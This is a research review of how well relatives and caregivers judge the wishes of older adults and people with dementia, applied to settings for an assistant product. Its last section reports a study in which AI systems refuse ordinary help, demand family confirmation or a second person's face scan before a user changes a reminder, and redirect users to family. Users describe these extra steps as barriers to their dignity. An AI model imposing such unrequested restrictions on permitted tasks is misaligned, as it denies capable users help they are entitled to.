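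Clayton and colleagues are also more hopeful about talking beforehand. In one study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the pair had discussed end-of-life care in detail. But two analyses of a sample of 2,750 pairs found no gain in accuracy from such planning. The 2006 review's negative result concerned one-off informal conversations, so longer or repeated ones may still help. Families who talked in detail may also already have understood each other better.

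### Is the person's own answer the right standard?

So far this section has judged proxy answers by how closely they match the person's own. The best-known argument for doing so comes from the "disability paradox", the finding that many people with serious disabilities report a good life, which outsiders don't expect. In the 1999 paper that made the term familiar, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that just over half of their interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

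One explanation is that people adapt. They find new ways of doing things and may come to care less about what they can no longer do, while an observer still sees the loss. Even relatives' ratings seem to follow the disability more closely than the person's own do. A review of EQ-5D studies in dementia, summarised by Rand and Caiels, found that people's ratings of their own health were associated with anxiety and depression but not with the severity of their dementia, while proxies' ratings were strongly associated with severity and difficult behaviour. On this view, the mother's answer is the standard, and her son's lower rating mainly shows how her condition looks from outside.

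The usual reply is that self-reports contain errors too. Someone with dementia may not notice what has changed. In the studies of Alzheimer's disease that Rand and Caiels describe, people rated their ability to do everyday tasks higher than their carers did and often reported no disability, with 41% of EQ-5D scores at the top of the scale. Some people with intellectual disabilities tend to say yes to whatever an interviewer asks, which researchers call acquiescence. Others pick the ends of a scale, or the answer they think will please the interviewer.

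Fellinger and colleagues admit that such habits could explain part of the gap in their study, and their checks only partly settle whether they do. People's answers were fairly stable over six months (ICC 0.75) and agreed far better with their own earlier answers than with any caregiver's, but someone who always chooses the happiest face would also answer consistently.

The researchers therefore asked participants to show how good their lives were by adjusting the brightness of a lamp. At the second interview, among participants who had understood the questions well, brightness correlated with self-reports (0.44) but not significantly with any caregiver's rating. In the wider group, the correlation with self-reports was weaker, perhaps because the idea of using brightness to represent happiness is itself hard to grasp.

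Poor insight and acquiescence can't be the whole explanation, because a gap also appears where neither is an obvious problem. In Bangladesh, caregivers' overall ratings were lower than adolescents' own by about the same amount for adolescents without a disability as for those with cerebral palsy. Tol and colleagues also found a gap among orthopaedic patients with no cognitive impairment. Engel and colleagues note evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can rate their own quality of life reliably. Findings are mixed on whether the gap widens as dementia gets worse.

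Rand and Caiels doubt that self-report should always be the standard, and suggest treating a proxy report as a separate source of information. That seems right for matters of fact. If the mother says she is steady on her feet and her son says a neighbour had to walk her home, neither answer settles whether she is steady, and the company would learn more from the neighbour or from a physiotherapist's balance test.

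A proxy can't know better than she does how she feels about her life, since the World Health Organization defines quality of life as a person's own perception of their position in life. But a badly worded question can fail to bring out her view, so the sensible response to acquiescence is a better interview. Practice may help, since agreement in the Austrian study rose at the second attempt. Asking the question both ways round would help too. If she says yes to both "Should your son get a message when you go out?" and "Should your outings stay private?", the company hasn't yet learned what she wants.

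Choices about how to live depend on both facts and preferences. Her son may be right that she underestimates her risk of falling, and if so, someone should explain the risk to her before she decides. But she could accept everything he says about her balance and still not want the alert.

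## Do proxies lean toward safety and control?

Worried relatives are thought to care too much about safety and too little about freedom. If that is right, the son will tend to turn on the door alert where his mother would leave it off, and a company that takes its settings from sons and daughters will build an assistant that monitors its users more than they want. *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) cites a 2018 paper by Shelton and colleagues for the similar view that relatives who end up making the decisions are likely to give less weight than the older person does to autonomy and relationships, and more to physical health and safety.

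A son could lean toward safety because he misjudges what his mother values, or he could know what she values and choose safety anyway. Researchers have mostly studied the misjudgement, and their findings don't fit the usual account very well.

### Do caregivers overrate safety?

Reamy, Kim and colleagues (2011) interviewed 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and, separately, each person's main family caregiver. They asked about five values: autonomy, not being a burden, control, family and safety. One question was how important it was to the person to spend their own money as they wanted (Medical Xpress, *Caregivers and their relatives disagree about care given, received*, 2011). The caregivers had to say how important they thought each value was to the person (WHYY, *Caregivers, those they care for don't see eye to eye*), so their answers were predictions.

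On average, caregivers guessed too low on all five values, including safety. If they had been projecting their own worries onto their relatives, they should have guessed too high on safety. Steven Zarit, who led the study, thinks the caregivers had come to see their relatives as unable to make everyday decisions, which would lower their guesses about every value.

Caregivers could still lean toward safety in relative terms, by discounting autonomy more than they discount safety. To test this, we need the size of each gap. Miller (2016), in *Planning for Dementia Care Together*, measured four such gaps in a pilot study of 42 pairs at a university hospital in the Pacific Northwest. The patients had mild to moderate dementia, and 70% of the caregivers were their adult children. Patients and caregivers each rated how much various things mattered to the patient, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (very).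 One of the autonomy questions, about how important it is to "come and go as you please", comes close to the issue raised by the company's door alert.

The first two columns of figures below are calculated from each pair's average and the gap between its members, both of which Miller reports.

| Value | Patients' own rating | Caregivers' estimate | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
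| Autonomy | 2.53 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Not being a burden | 2.62 | 2.13 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Safety and quality of care | 2.63 | 2.37 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Social contact | 2.40 | 2.19 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The caregivers did discount autonomy more than safety, but only by 0.07 points. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate from a sample of this size tends to miss by chance. If the errors in the two gaps are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between them is

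√(0.07² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.09

which is more than the difference itself. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.25, so the pilot is compatible with a moderate relative lean toward safety, with none, and with a small lean the other way. The same families supplied both gaps, so the errors are probably related, and that would make the comparison sharper. But the correlation would have to reach about 0.86 before a difference of 0.07 passed the usual test of significance.

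The gap for not being a burden exceeds the safety gap by 0.23, a little over twice the standard error of that difference. With six pairs of gaps to compare, one result like this isn't very surprising. The burden gap also isn't a lean toward safety, since a daughter who doesn't see how much her father minds being a burden may do more for him than he wants.

The measurements are rough too. Patients' answers to the questions within each group were not very consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.51 for autonomy and 0.62 for safety, where 1 is the maximum. The safety questions also covered quality of care and crime, which have little to do with a door alert. And a three-point scale produces some underrating by itself, because any wrong guess about a patient who answers 3 must be too low, and the patients' averages suggest that 3 was a common answer.

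*Care Values in Dementia* (2018) has a much larger sample, 228 pairs living in the community, but it can't settle whether the lean is relative because it left out safety, which the three trials it combined had measured with different questions. Caregivers' ratings of autonomy were almost exactly right on average, with a gap of 0.01, compared with 0.15 for not being a burden, 0.15 for choosing who helps with care, and 0.11 for social activities.

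Still, the correlation between the two sets of autonomy ratings was only 0.38, so many caregivers guessed too high or too low. The researchers also sorted the families statistically into two groups. In the larger group (75% of families), caregivers slightly overrated autonomy, by 0.03, and were nearly right about not being a burden. In the other 25%, they underrated autonomy by 0.14 and not being a burden by 0.57. Families were more likely to be in this second group if the caregiver reported a strained relationship, or if the person had a confirmed dementia diagnosis or more impaired thinking.

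The hospital patients were more impaired than the people in the larger study, averaging 21 rather than 24 on the same 30-point test of memory and thinking. This may be why their caregivers discounted autonomy and caregivers in the larger study mostly didn't. How the caregivers were related to the people they cared for seems a less likely explanation. Spouses and partners made up 65% of caregivers in the larger study and 30% in the hospital, but being a spouse made no difference to which group a family fell into.

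Caregivers' estimates may also fall over time. *Care Values in Dementia* cites a follow-up by Reamy and colleagues, *Values and Preferences of Individuals With Dementia*, in which caregivers came to think that these values mattered less to the person. Other studies have found that people's own accounts of their values stay fairly stable. A company that asked the son again in three years might therefore get a more restrictive answer even if his mother's view had not changed.

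### Ten mothers, ten children and three devices

People can rate how important several values are without choosing between them. The son could know exactly how much his mother values coming and going as she pleases, give both that and safety a 3, and still switch on the alert. To find out what relatives would choose, researchers have to ask about decisions that trade one value against another.

Berridge and Wetle did this with 18 women in and around a mid-sized US city, all clients of Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to people who have trouble leaving home. The women lived alone, had several chronic conditions and were 77 years old on average. Ten of them had a son or daughter who also took part. Meals on Wheels did not invite clients who seemed to have dementia or cognitive decline, so none of these mothers needed anyone to answer for her.

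The interviewer met mothers and children separately and described three devices: a location tracker, activity sensors around the home, and web cameras that run all day. Each description began with Theresa, a fictional older woman, because people in pilot interviews had talked more freely when they could discuss someone else first. The interviewer then asked the mothers about themselves and the children about their mothers, and showed everyone seven cards, each naming a value the device might affect, such as safety, privacy or social life.

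| Device | Mothers open to it, now or later | Children open to it | Families that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracker | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 |
| Activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 |
| Web cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 |

The last column is deduced from the two counts. Whenever a mother and her child disagreed, the child favoured the device, so the number of families that disagreed is the difference between the counts.

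Ten families is a small sample, and Berridge and Wetle say they did not design the interviews to produce figures that generalise. Even so, the result for cameras is unlikely to be due to chance. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way about once in 32 tries. The three disagreements over sensors would all go the same way once in four tries, and the single disagreement over tracking is almost no evidence. So the study gives fair evidence that these children were keener than their mothers on cameras, but only weak evidence that they were keener on the milder devices.

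Some of the children misjudged their mothers. One mother said that sensors would make Theresa feel as though the Gestapo were checking on her, and she didn't want them for herself either, but her daughter predicted that she "wouldn't mind any of it". Three children who were already thinking about installing a camera said it would have no effect on privacy, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras, mainly because of privacy.

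Other children correctly guessed that their mothers would object and wanted the device anyway. "My mother would hate that, and I would love it," said one. Another wanted it as a caregiver but would not have wanted it in their mother's place. Asking these children to predict their mothers' views would have revealed the objections, but it would not have worked with the daughter who was sure her mother wouldn't mind.

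The children's views on how to reach a decision are perhaps more worrying than their views on the devices:

- All ten thought their mothers would not understand what the devices did. Every mother had already explained all three in her own words, including what information the device collected and who would see it.
- Seven of the ten thought it wasn't important for their mothers to understand fully. One daughter, talking about a camera, thought that the less her mother knew the better, since the details would make it seem "too imposing".
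- Nine of the ten were confident that they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring. One said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted." A son thought that an authority figure could sway his mother, though he considered the same monitoring "too far" for himself.

Expecting to persuade someone isn't the same as overruling her. Family members often persuade each other, and the son who mentioned authority figures also thought he would have to explain exactly where the information went. But persuasion respects a person's choice only if she understands what she is agreeing to, and most of these children were prepared to go ahead without that understanding. On this point the study does show a readiness to take control, at least in hypothetical decisions, since nobody in it had used the devices and no child had yet tried to persuade a mother.

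Several of the mothers liked the idea that their children could find them if they fell or were attacked, but some of the same women disliked being findable at all times. Losing privacy would also have meant losing independence. One woman would be afraid to "cheat" by taking something from the refrigerator if a camera were watching. Most of the mothers worried about exposing romantic relationships. One told the interviewer at the end that she was in love, and that it felt like being 35 again. Even a well-meaning child can't take a relationship into account when deciding about a sensor if they don't know about it.

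The children didn't all agree either. One daughter, for example, said that "everyone has the right to fail" and that she would feel confused if she had to decide about these devices at a discharge from rehab.

### Relatives who would take no for an answer

The best evidence against a general lean comes from people who have more reason than most to want monitoring. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 only children aged 28 to 45 who had settled in Europe while their parents stayed behind, in China in 22 cases. They could not drop in on their parents and had no siblings to do it for them. The interviews averaged about two hours and covered wearable devices, home sensors, cameras and a care robot.

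The participants considered this technology mainly to keep their parents safe and well, but many thought a parent's wishes should come before everything else, including the parent's health and the participants' own peace of mind. Many also thought that installing a device in secret would be disrespectful, even if it improved the parent's care. Several looked for a compromise, such as a camera the parent could switch off, or sensors only in risky places like the bath. One pointed out that a parent can turn off a sensor more easily than dismiss a paid carer.

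A minority took a different view when parents were very ill, highly dependent or in immediate danger, and a couple of participants would then install devices over a parent's objections. One said that if his mother showed signs of dementia, he would install the sensors first and tell her later, because he didn't want to hurt her pride. But he refused to watch her on camera whatever her condition, comparing it to a prison. His willingness to override her therefore depended on the device as well as her health. Similarly, the disagreements in the American study were greater for more intrusive devices.

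One participant thought that Chinese parents might refuse a device only because they didn't want to trouble their children, which would make it hard to take a refusal at face value. He may sometimes be right, and in the hospital pilot, not being a burden was the value that caregivers underrated most. But a child who reasons this way can dismiss any refusal. The parent's reason matters too, and asking the parent is the obvious way to learn it.

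This evidence shows less agreement with parents than it first seems to. Tian and colleagues interviewed only the children, so we don't know what the parents would have accepted. The participants were unusually well educated (19 of the 26 had a master's degree or a doctorate), and they recruited one another partly by word of mouth. Most were talking about future care for parents who were still managing, and it is easier to promise to respect a refusal before a parent has had a bad fall. The researchers also describe their findings with words like "many" and "a couple", so we can't tell what share of these children would override a parent.

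### Do professionals tolerate more risk?

In some cases, a professional worries less than a son or daughter does. *In constant search of the good*, a study of what it means to live well with dementia, describes a daughter whose mother had repeatedly flushed her underwear down the toilet. The mother's social housing agency did not contact the daughter, citing the mother's privacy. The daughter felt that the agency had ignored how much she wanted to be involved.

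One story can't establish a pattern, though. A landlord doesn't live with a daughter's worry, and may have rules about what it can disclose. Some professionals are stricter, like the paid carer described earlier who kept a man away from the caramel bars. Others seem unsure. Managers of Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, have told Berridge that they expect families to clash over monitoring and that they struggle to say when siding with the caregiver would be ethical. A proper test would ask a relative and a professional who both know the person about the same risk, and ask the person too.

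### Which proxies, and which decisions

The claim that proxies lean toward safety and control is too broad for this evidence. The support is better for some proxies than for others:

- Adult children of mothers who can speak for themselves were more willing than their mothers to use cameras, and perhaps sensors. They also underestimated how well their mothers would understand the devices. All of this rests on ten families, most of them white, and on no fathers at all.
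- Family caregivers of people with mild to moderate dementia tend to underrate what the person values, including safety. Nobody has shown that they discount autonomy more than safety, and in early dementia most of them seem to judge the importance of autonomy about right on average.
- Spouses were the largest group of caregivers in the 2018 study, where autonomy showed no average gap. The two studies of monitoring devices asked only sons and daughters, so they can't tell us whether a husband would want a camera more than his wife does.
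- Only children living abroad often say that they would respect a refusal, but some make exceptions for a parent with dementia or in serious danger.
- For professionals, there are only scattered cases, and they point in both directions.

The type of decision matters at least as much. Of the company's three switches, the door alert is the closest to what these studies examined. It resembles location tracking, where mothers and children differed least, so the company should not assume that the son wants the alert and his mother doesn't. That assumption would be more reasonable if he asked for a camera in her kitchen. On payments, Reamy and colleagues' results suggest that he may underestimate how much spending her own money matters to her, but they don't show whether he would block a small purchase. None of these studies covered whether people should be able to change their own reminders.

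## Why would someone who cares about the user answer differently?

The son might want the door alert on because he has misjudged his mother, or because people will call him if she falls. Evidence supports both kinds of explanation, but it doesn't show that people are always more cautious when they decide for someone else.

### Guessing from one's own preferences

People asked what someone else wants often start from what they would want themselves, which researchers call projection or assumed similarity. Moorman and Inoue (2013), in *Predicting a Partner's End‐of‐Life Preferences, or Substituting One's Own?*, studied 1,075 American couples aged 18 to 64. Participants' reports of their partners' wishes were related to the partners' actual wishes, but also to what the participants wanted for themselves. People in better relationships projected more, and married people projected more than unmarried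 people living with a partner. Closeness may make it easier to assume that the other person agrees.

Instructions may not prevent projection. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, people told to take a family member's point of view still tended to project their own life stories. After the researchers adjusted for this, predictions were better than chance. Siblings predicted each other best, while parents and children did worst.

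Projection is far from total, though. *Gender-dependence of substituted judgment on quality of life in patients with dementia* compared proxies' ratings of their own lives with the ratings they thought the patients would give. The two were moderately correlated for marriage, family and friends (0.48 to 0.49), barely for mood (0.15) and not at all for memory (−0.005). Relatives often share a family and friends, so some of the correlation in those areas may reflect real similarity rather than projection.

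Projection doesn't always lead to the safer choice either. A son who would hate to be tracked may assume that his mother would hate it too, and leave the alert off. Projection also can't explain why some adult children in the monitoring study wanted devices for their mothers that they would have refused for themselves.

A confident proxy may also see no need to check. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, surveyed 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 and over. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well. They rated how important 11 things were to their partner on a four-point scale, and got an average of 5.1 exactly right. They correctly judged whether something was broadly important or not for an average of 8.6. Confident people were more accurate, but many were still overconfident.

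### Choosing more safety than the person would choose

Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, gave 270 American students eight imaginary situations involving physical safety, such as whether to keep a plane seat next to someone with flu. One group chose for themselves, another chose for a particular friend, and a third predicted what a friend would choose. Students took the risky option 30.5% of the time for themselves but only 18.0% for a friend. The third group predicted that friends would take it 32.4% of the time, so wrong guesses about what friends would choose can't explain the extra caution.

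The students also answered four questions about romance, such as whether to ask an attractive person to dance. They chose the risk 54.9% of the time for themselves and 77.2% of the time for a friend. Stone and colleagues argue that people deciding for others follow social norms, which favour caution about injury and taking risks in romance. When deciding for themselves, people also weigh things such as inconvenience or embarrassment. However, the researchers deliberately picked situations with a clear norm, and the effect may be weaker where there isn't one.

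Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, found a similar difference between predicting someone's decision and deciding for them. They asked 153 people aged 18 to 80 to imagine an illness that would be fatal without treatment. The treatment's chance of success ranged from 90% to 10%, and if it failed, the patient would survive but be bedbound or unaware. Participants decided for themselves, decided for their partner and predicted their partner's decision.

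On average, people accepted treatment for their partner at a chance of success 6.7 percentage points lower than they required for themselves. They expected their partner to accept a chance only 1.9 points lower than their own minimum, and that difference could easily be due to luck. The other 4.8 points came from accepting a lower chance than they thought their partner would. It's debatable whether this was cautious, because treatment made their partner more likely to live but also raised the risk of severe disability.

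Fear of losing the person may be one reason, but the evidence is mixed. In *Valuing child and adolescent health*, one participant called the wish to keep someone alive in any state "selfish because you want them to still stay". In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, people feared their partner's death more than their own, but those who feared it most were no more likely to accept treatment.

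The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people are more cautious for others. The same three researchers pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*). Their effect sizes can be read like the SMD, with a negative figure meaning that people took less risk for others than for themselves:

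- All decisions: 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.11)
- Medical decisions: −0.27 (−0.43 to −0.11)
- Financial decisions: 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12)
- Decisions about relationships: 0.55 (0.29 to 0.82)

The medical and relationship decisions were hypothetical, and all the relationship studies used or adapted the same set of scenarios. Batteux and colleagues' estimates don't support their conclusion that people take less medical risk for someone close than for a stranger. The effect was −0.26 for close others and −0.32 for strangers, and the estimate for strangers was very uncertain.

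Another meta-analysis, *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), also found little difference on average. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reports that the meta-analysis found an overall effect of 0.10, and effects of −0.66 to −0.78 in studies of imaginary high-stakes decisions. In four experiments, Mayiwar asked 1,337 people working in Norway, including financial advisers and hospital leaders, to choose between safe and risky options in decisions about pensions, layoffs or pay. They chose either for themselves or for a client or colleague, and the choices showed no consistent difference between the two. The experiments were large enough to detect effects as big as those in the high-stakes studies, but not very small ones.

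On this evidence, the son is more likely to be overcautious about his mother's walks than about her small payments. Even that is uncertain, because most of the financial studies used small sums and none tested a son who worries that someone will cheat his mother.

### Responsibility, blame and the first bad fall

Family caregivers live with outcomes that participants in experiments only imagine. For *Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home* (2021), Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues interviewed 10 Dutch-speaking caregivers who between them had looked after 13 people with dementia. All of them valued both safety and autonomy, and they supported the person's wishes as long as there were no serious incidents or behaviour problems. Later they put safety first, often after an injury or police involvement.

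In 10 of the 13 cases, the caregivers or professionals had done something without the person's consent or despite their resistance. They had forced nine people to wash and locked six in the house. These figures don't show how common such measures are, because the researchers looked for caregivers who had faced this kind of dilemma.

The caregivers felt responsible around the clock and feared blame if something went wrong. One no longer dared let their partner go out alone because he had fallen several times and "people have called me about this". Another expected to feel guilty if anything happened but thought the guilt would be undeserved. Those who shared decisions with others felt less burdened, but some felt pressured by relatives who disagreed about the risks.

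Some caregivers step in before an accident happens. Eight caregivers in *Safety or Autonomy in Dementia Care at Home* (Moermans, Bleijlevens and colleagues, 2020) said they took calculated risks until they expected danger, and then took control. This short report may draw on some of the same interviews.

Professionals may find risk easier to accept because they bear less of it. In *I just keep thinking that I don’t want to rely on people*, Rapaport, Burton and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 people with dementia, 22 family carers and 19 professionals in England. The professionals and the people with dementia put autonomy first, while the family carers put avoiding harm first. Professionals encouraged "positive risk-taking", but carers often felt left to deal with the consequences. This is better evidence of a difference between relatives and professionals than a few isolated cases, although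 most of the interviewees were not talking about the same person.

In *A qualitative study of family members’ perspectives regarding decision-making*, Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues (2024) heard a similar complaint from 13 relatives of Norwegian nursing home residents. The relatives thought staff gave residents' choices too much weight compared with their well-being and safety. Staff let one woman refuse food in the evening, and her blood sugar was very low the next morning. Her daughter asked where the professional judgement was, and suspected that professionals were afraid of being accused of coercion.

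If she was right, fear of blame can also make people less restrictive, depending on what others are likely to blame them for. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* proposes a related idea, that people who may face blame prefer sure gains but avoid sure losses. They may gamble to avoid a sure loss, so the possibility of blame doesn't always make people cautious.

The Norwegian survey *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making* found that people accepted withholding treatment more readily for themselves than for patients described in written cases. The paper suggests that people may be reluctant to take responsibility for another person's death, even a hypothetical one.

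### Strain and low mood

A tired or depressed relative may see the person's life as worse than it is. In the study that compared proxies' own lives with patients' lives, proxies with more symptoms of depression expected the patient to give a lower rating (r = −0.299). These symptoms account for about 9% of the variation in proxies' predictions, and part of the correlation may arise because living with someone who is unhappy can be depressing.

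The evidence on strain is mixed. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD) self-rating and proxy*, relatives who felt more burdened in general gave lower ratings compared with the person's own, by about one QoL-AD point for every ten points on the burden scale. But relatives who were more distressed by the person's behaviour gave higher ratings compared with the person's own. The two kinds of strain probably overlap, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

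These studies were about quality of life rather than decisions to restrict someone. Moermans and colleagues come closer to that subject, because some caregivers in their study justified restrictions partly as a way to reduce their own stress.

### Who she was and what she can still do

The son remembers his mother as she was before she became ill. If she has adapted to her illness and he hasn't, he may underestimate how satisfied she is. *A qualitative exploration of the content and face validity of preference-based measures* raises this possibility but doesn't test it. According to *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke*, relatives may also remember patients as more independent before the illness than they were, which would exaggerate the loss.

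Some relatives treat a new preference as a symptom. One son in the Norwegian nursing home study thought that if his father refused care, there was "something wrong". A daughter recalled that her father would never have walked across a lawn when there was a path. He had stopped caring about such things, which she put down partly to age. A relative who knows the person's long-held values can sometimes spot confusion or distress that staff miss, but a new preference may also be a change of mind.

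Relatives can also misjudge abilities. In *The daily life of patients with dementia*, one evaluator watched 25 patients do everyday tasks in a simulated setting, while another asked their relatives about the same tasks. The relatives underestimated what the patients could do.

*Trajectories of cognitive and perceived functional decline in people with dementia* followed people with mild-to-moderate dementia over time. Their ratings of their own everyday abilities changed in line with their thinking and memory, but relatives and others who knew them reported a faster increase in difficulties. Those informants may have exaggerated the decline, or everyday abilities may have declined faster than thinking and memory.

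Caregivers can also overestimate what someone can do. In *Direct and indirect assessment of functional abilities in patients with Parkinson's disease*, people close to patients on the verge of dementia tended to overestimate the patients' abilities, including how well they managed money and medicines. So the company can't assume that the woman is more capable than her son thinks, but it could check by watching her make a payment.

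### What a locked door hides

Caregivers usually hear about a fall but may never hear about a walk that someone didn't take. In Moermans and colleagues' study, the caregivers who had used locks, restraints or sedating drugs did not mention harms such as feeling imprisoned. Those who decided against such measures considered the loss of dignity, and some accepted the risk of wandering. Perhaps the others had also thought about the loss of dignity but found it painful to discuss.

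People with dementia described these harms to Rapaport and colleagues. One woman living alone said her family wouldn't let her go out "in case something happens outside". A man described how a wife might take over a task until her husband forgot how to do it. Restrictions can make someone less able to manage later. They also make it hard for relatives to learn that they were too cautious, because nobody can see how many of the missed walks would have ended safely.

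How people learn about a risk may also affect what they choose for someone else. In money experiments by Zhou, Li and colleagues (*The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, 2024), people chose more conservatively for others than for themselves when they had learned the odds from experience, but not when the researchers described the odds to them. A relative's fall is very different from a lost bet, but a son whose idea of the risk comes mainly from one frightening evening might still benefit from knowing how often his mother goes out and comes home safely.

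### When neither of them is wrong

The mother and son could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the alert. Suppose that a year of going out without it is worth B = 10 to her, but adds a chance p that she will come to serious harm, which would cost her H = 200. These numbers are only illustrative. She accepts the risk when the benefit is greater than the expected harm:

B > p × H, so p < 10/200 = 5%

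Her son doesn't enjoy the walks himself, so he feels only 30% of the benefit. He feels all of the harm, and if it happens, he also bears a personal cost of C = 100 in guilt, blame and extra care. He accepts the risk when

0.3 × B > p × (H + C), so p < 3/300 = 1%

Both would accept a risk below 1% and refuse one above 5%, but they disagree about risks in between. Each is being reasonable about what they stand to gain or lose. The company still can't learn what she wants from his limit, because it reflects what he would lose and only part of what she would gain.

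In this example, the benefit he doesn't feel matters more than his personal cost, C. If C were zero, he would accept risks of up to 1.5% (3/200). If he felt the full benefit but still bore C, he would accept up to 3.3% (10/300). If C were above about 467, removing it would make more difference than getting him to feel the full benefit.

The model leaves out the worry and checking he has to put up with even if nothing goes wrong. If we count this burden as 2, his limit drops to about 0.3% (1/300). If we count it as more than 3, he will refuse any risk, and reassuring him about the odds won't help unless it also reduces his worry.

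The causes affect different parts of the calculation:

| Cause | Effect on the son's calculation | Error or real interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting his own preferences | Replaces her values for B and H with his, in either direction | Error, if he is trying to predict her answer |
| Responsibility and fear of blame | Usually raises C | Real interest |
| Workload and worry | Raises C, and adds a cost even if nothing goes wrong | Real interest |
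| Low mood | May lower his estimate of B | Error, if it distorts his view of her life |
| Comparing her with her past self | May lower his estimate of B or raise his estimate of p | Error if he misremembers, otherwise a different standard |
| Underrating what she can do | Raises his estimate of p | Error |
| Missing the cost of restriction | Lowers the share of B that he counts | Error |

Nobody seems to have measured all of these causes in the same families, so it isn't clear which matters most. But the company doesn't need to know that to respond sensibly to a particular son.

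Suppose the real risk is 0.8%, but he thinks it is 2% because he underrates his mother's balance. He refuses a risk he would accept if he knew the facts, and a physiotherapist's assessment might change his mind. If the real risk is 3% and he knows it, the assessment will only confirm his estimate. He may instead need a neighbour to take some of the calls, or the rest of the family to agree not to blame him if she falls. His mother would still accept the risk, and his need for help is not in itself a reason to keep the alert on.

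## What happens when caregivers' answers shape AI for people with cognitive impairment?

If the company follows the son's answer, his limit becomes a rule that his mother faces every day. A 60-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment described a rule like this. When an AI system asked him whether to change the time of a reminder, he assumed he could press the button himself. The system then told him that his family had to confirm the change, and it required a scan of a second person's face before going ahead.

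He is one of 45 people in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, the study of generative AI by Yibo Meng, Jingruo Chen and colleagues. The researchers interviewed 31 of them directly, 22 with mild impairment and nine with moderate impairment. Caregivers spoke for the other 14, three with moderate impairment and all 11 with severe impairment. The paper's text counts seven doctors and seven relatives among the caregivers, but its participant table lists six and eight. The systems included chatbots for medical questions, memory-training tools, health apps and conversational companions, and many people used more than one.

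### Five ways to make a system safer

The researchers found five "mechanisms" in these systems:

- AI capability constraint limits what the system will say, or how sure it sounds. A man who asked whether his dizziness was serious learned only that it could have many causes and that he should contact a doctor. The researchers thought this made him trust the system more. Another man sometimes wanted "a general idea, not really to see a doctor".
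- Human oversight embedding brings in someone else to interpret or approve a decision. The face scan is one example. In another, a system told a 70-year-old man not to decide by himself, so he handed the phone to his daughter, who read the advice and told him what to do.
- Cognitive engagement maintenance gets people to think for themselves before it gives them an answer. When a man couldn't find his medicine, the system asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered.
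- Human–AI relationship regulation limits how long or how intimately people can chat. One man's doctor thought he was too fond of talking to AI and recommended an interface designed for people with cognitive impairment. He joked that "the robot will actually push me away".
- Risk transparency and control covers warnings, recording notices and permission settings. One woman's son decided which settings could be on. Another woman stopped what she was doing when a message told her to contact her family, although she didn't fully understand why.

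Of the five, only cognitive engagement maintenance mainly supports the person's own thinking. The other four reduce risk by restricting the system, the user or both. These restrictions can also accumulate. "I think these accessibility designs themselves are big barriers," said a 66-year-old woman, who complained that tasks she could once finish alone now took many steps and involved other people.

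### Dignity for users, oversight for caregivers

Almost all the participants with mild impairment described some conflict between the help and their independence. The man who had asked about his dizziness also disliked being told to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. The man who encountered the face scan wanted to chat with AI like anyone else, and said "this kind of care makes me suffocate".

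Caregivers were more concerned with controlling risk and being able to oversee what happened. One doctor welcomed human checkpoints because "at least doctors are accountable". Another was glad when a system flagged uncertainty, because she worried about wrong information reaching patients.

This contrast is harder to interpret than it looks because the two groups were talking about different people. The users with mild impairment spoke for themselves, while every caregiver spoke for someone with moderate or severe impairment. A relative might want a face scan for a man who can no longer follow a menu but think it absurd for the man who just wanted to move a reminder.

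The interviewers also asked patients and caregivers different questions. They asked patients which decisions felt like their own. They prompted caregivers to discuss safety and controllability, among other topics, though caregivers could also say that a restriction was excessive.

The results are also hard to apply to sons and daughters, because every caregiver the paper quotes praising the four protective mechanisms is a doctor. The relatives it quotes mostly describe how the person uses the system and who helps. The quotations show that some doctors like these checks, but not whether the son in the example would want a lock on his mother's reminders.

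### How the conflict drops out of the data

Complaints were almost absent from the accounts of people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues call this the "dissolution of structural tension", and they warn against reading it as a sign that the design works. Their findings suggest how a conflict could disappear from the data without anyone resolving it:

1. The person uses the system less. One relative said the family opened it only when there was a problem, which leaves fewer occasions for the system to refuse anything.
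2. The person expects less from it. A man who used to ask a lot of questions now mainly checks his reminders, so he has less reason to mind an app that won't explain things.
3. Caregivers take over the awkward parts. "We basically click for him, and he just follows," said one. The extra steps still exist, but now they tire the caregiver. Some doctors and relatives also check the AI's suggestions before the person acts on them.
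4. The person may find it harder to notice a restriction, compare it with how things used to be, or object to it.
5. Researchers interview the caregiver. One said of his relative, "She just does whatever she's told," and added that she showed no sign of finding it troublesome. He could see that she complied, but not what she thought about it.

The researchers also removed or qualified caregivers' claims about what the person felt. This kept guesses out of the results, but it also meant they could hardly include an objection from someone with severe impairment unless a caregiver had seen it in that person's behaviour.

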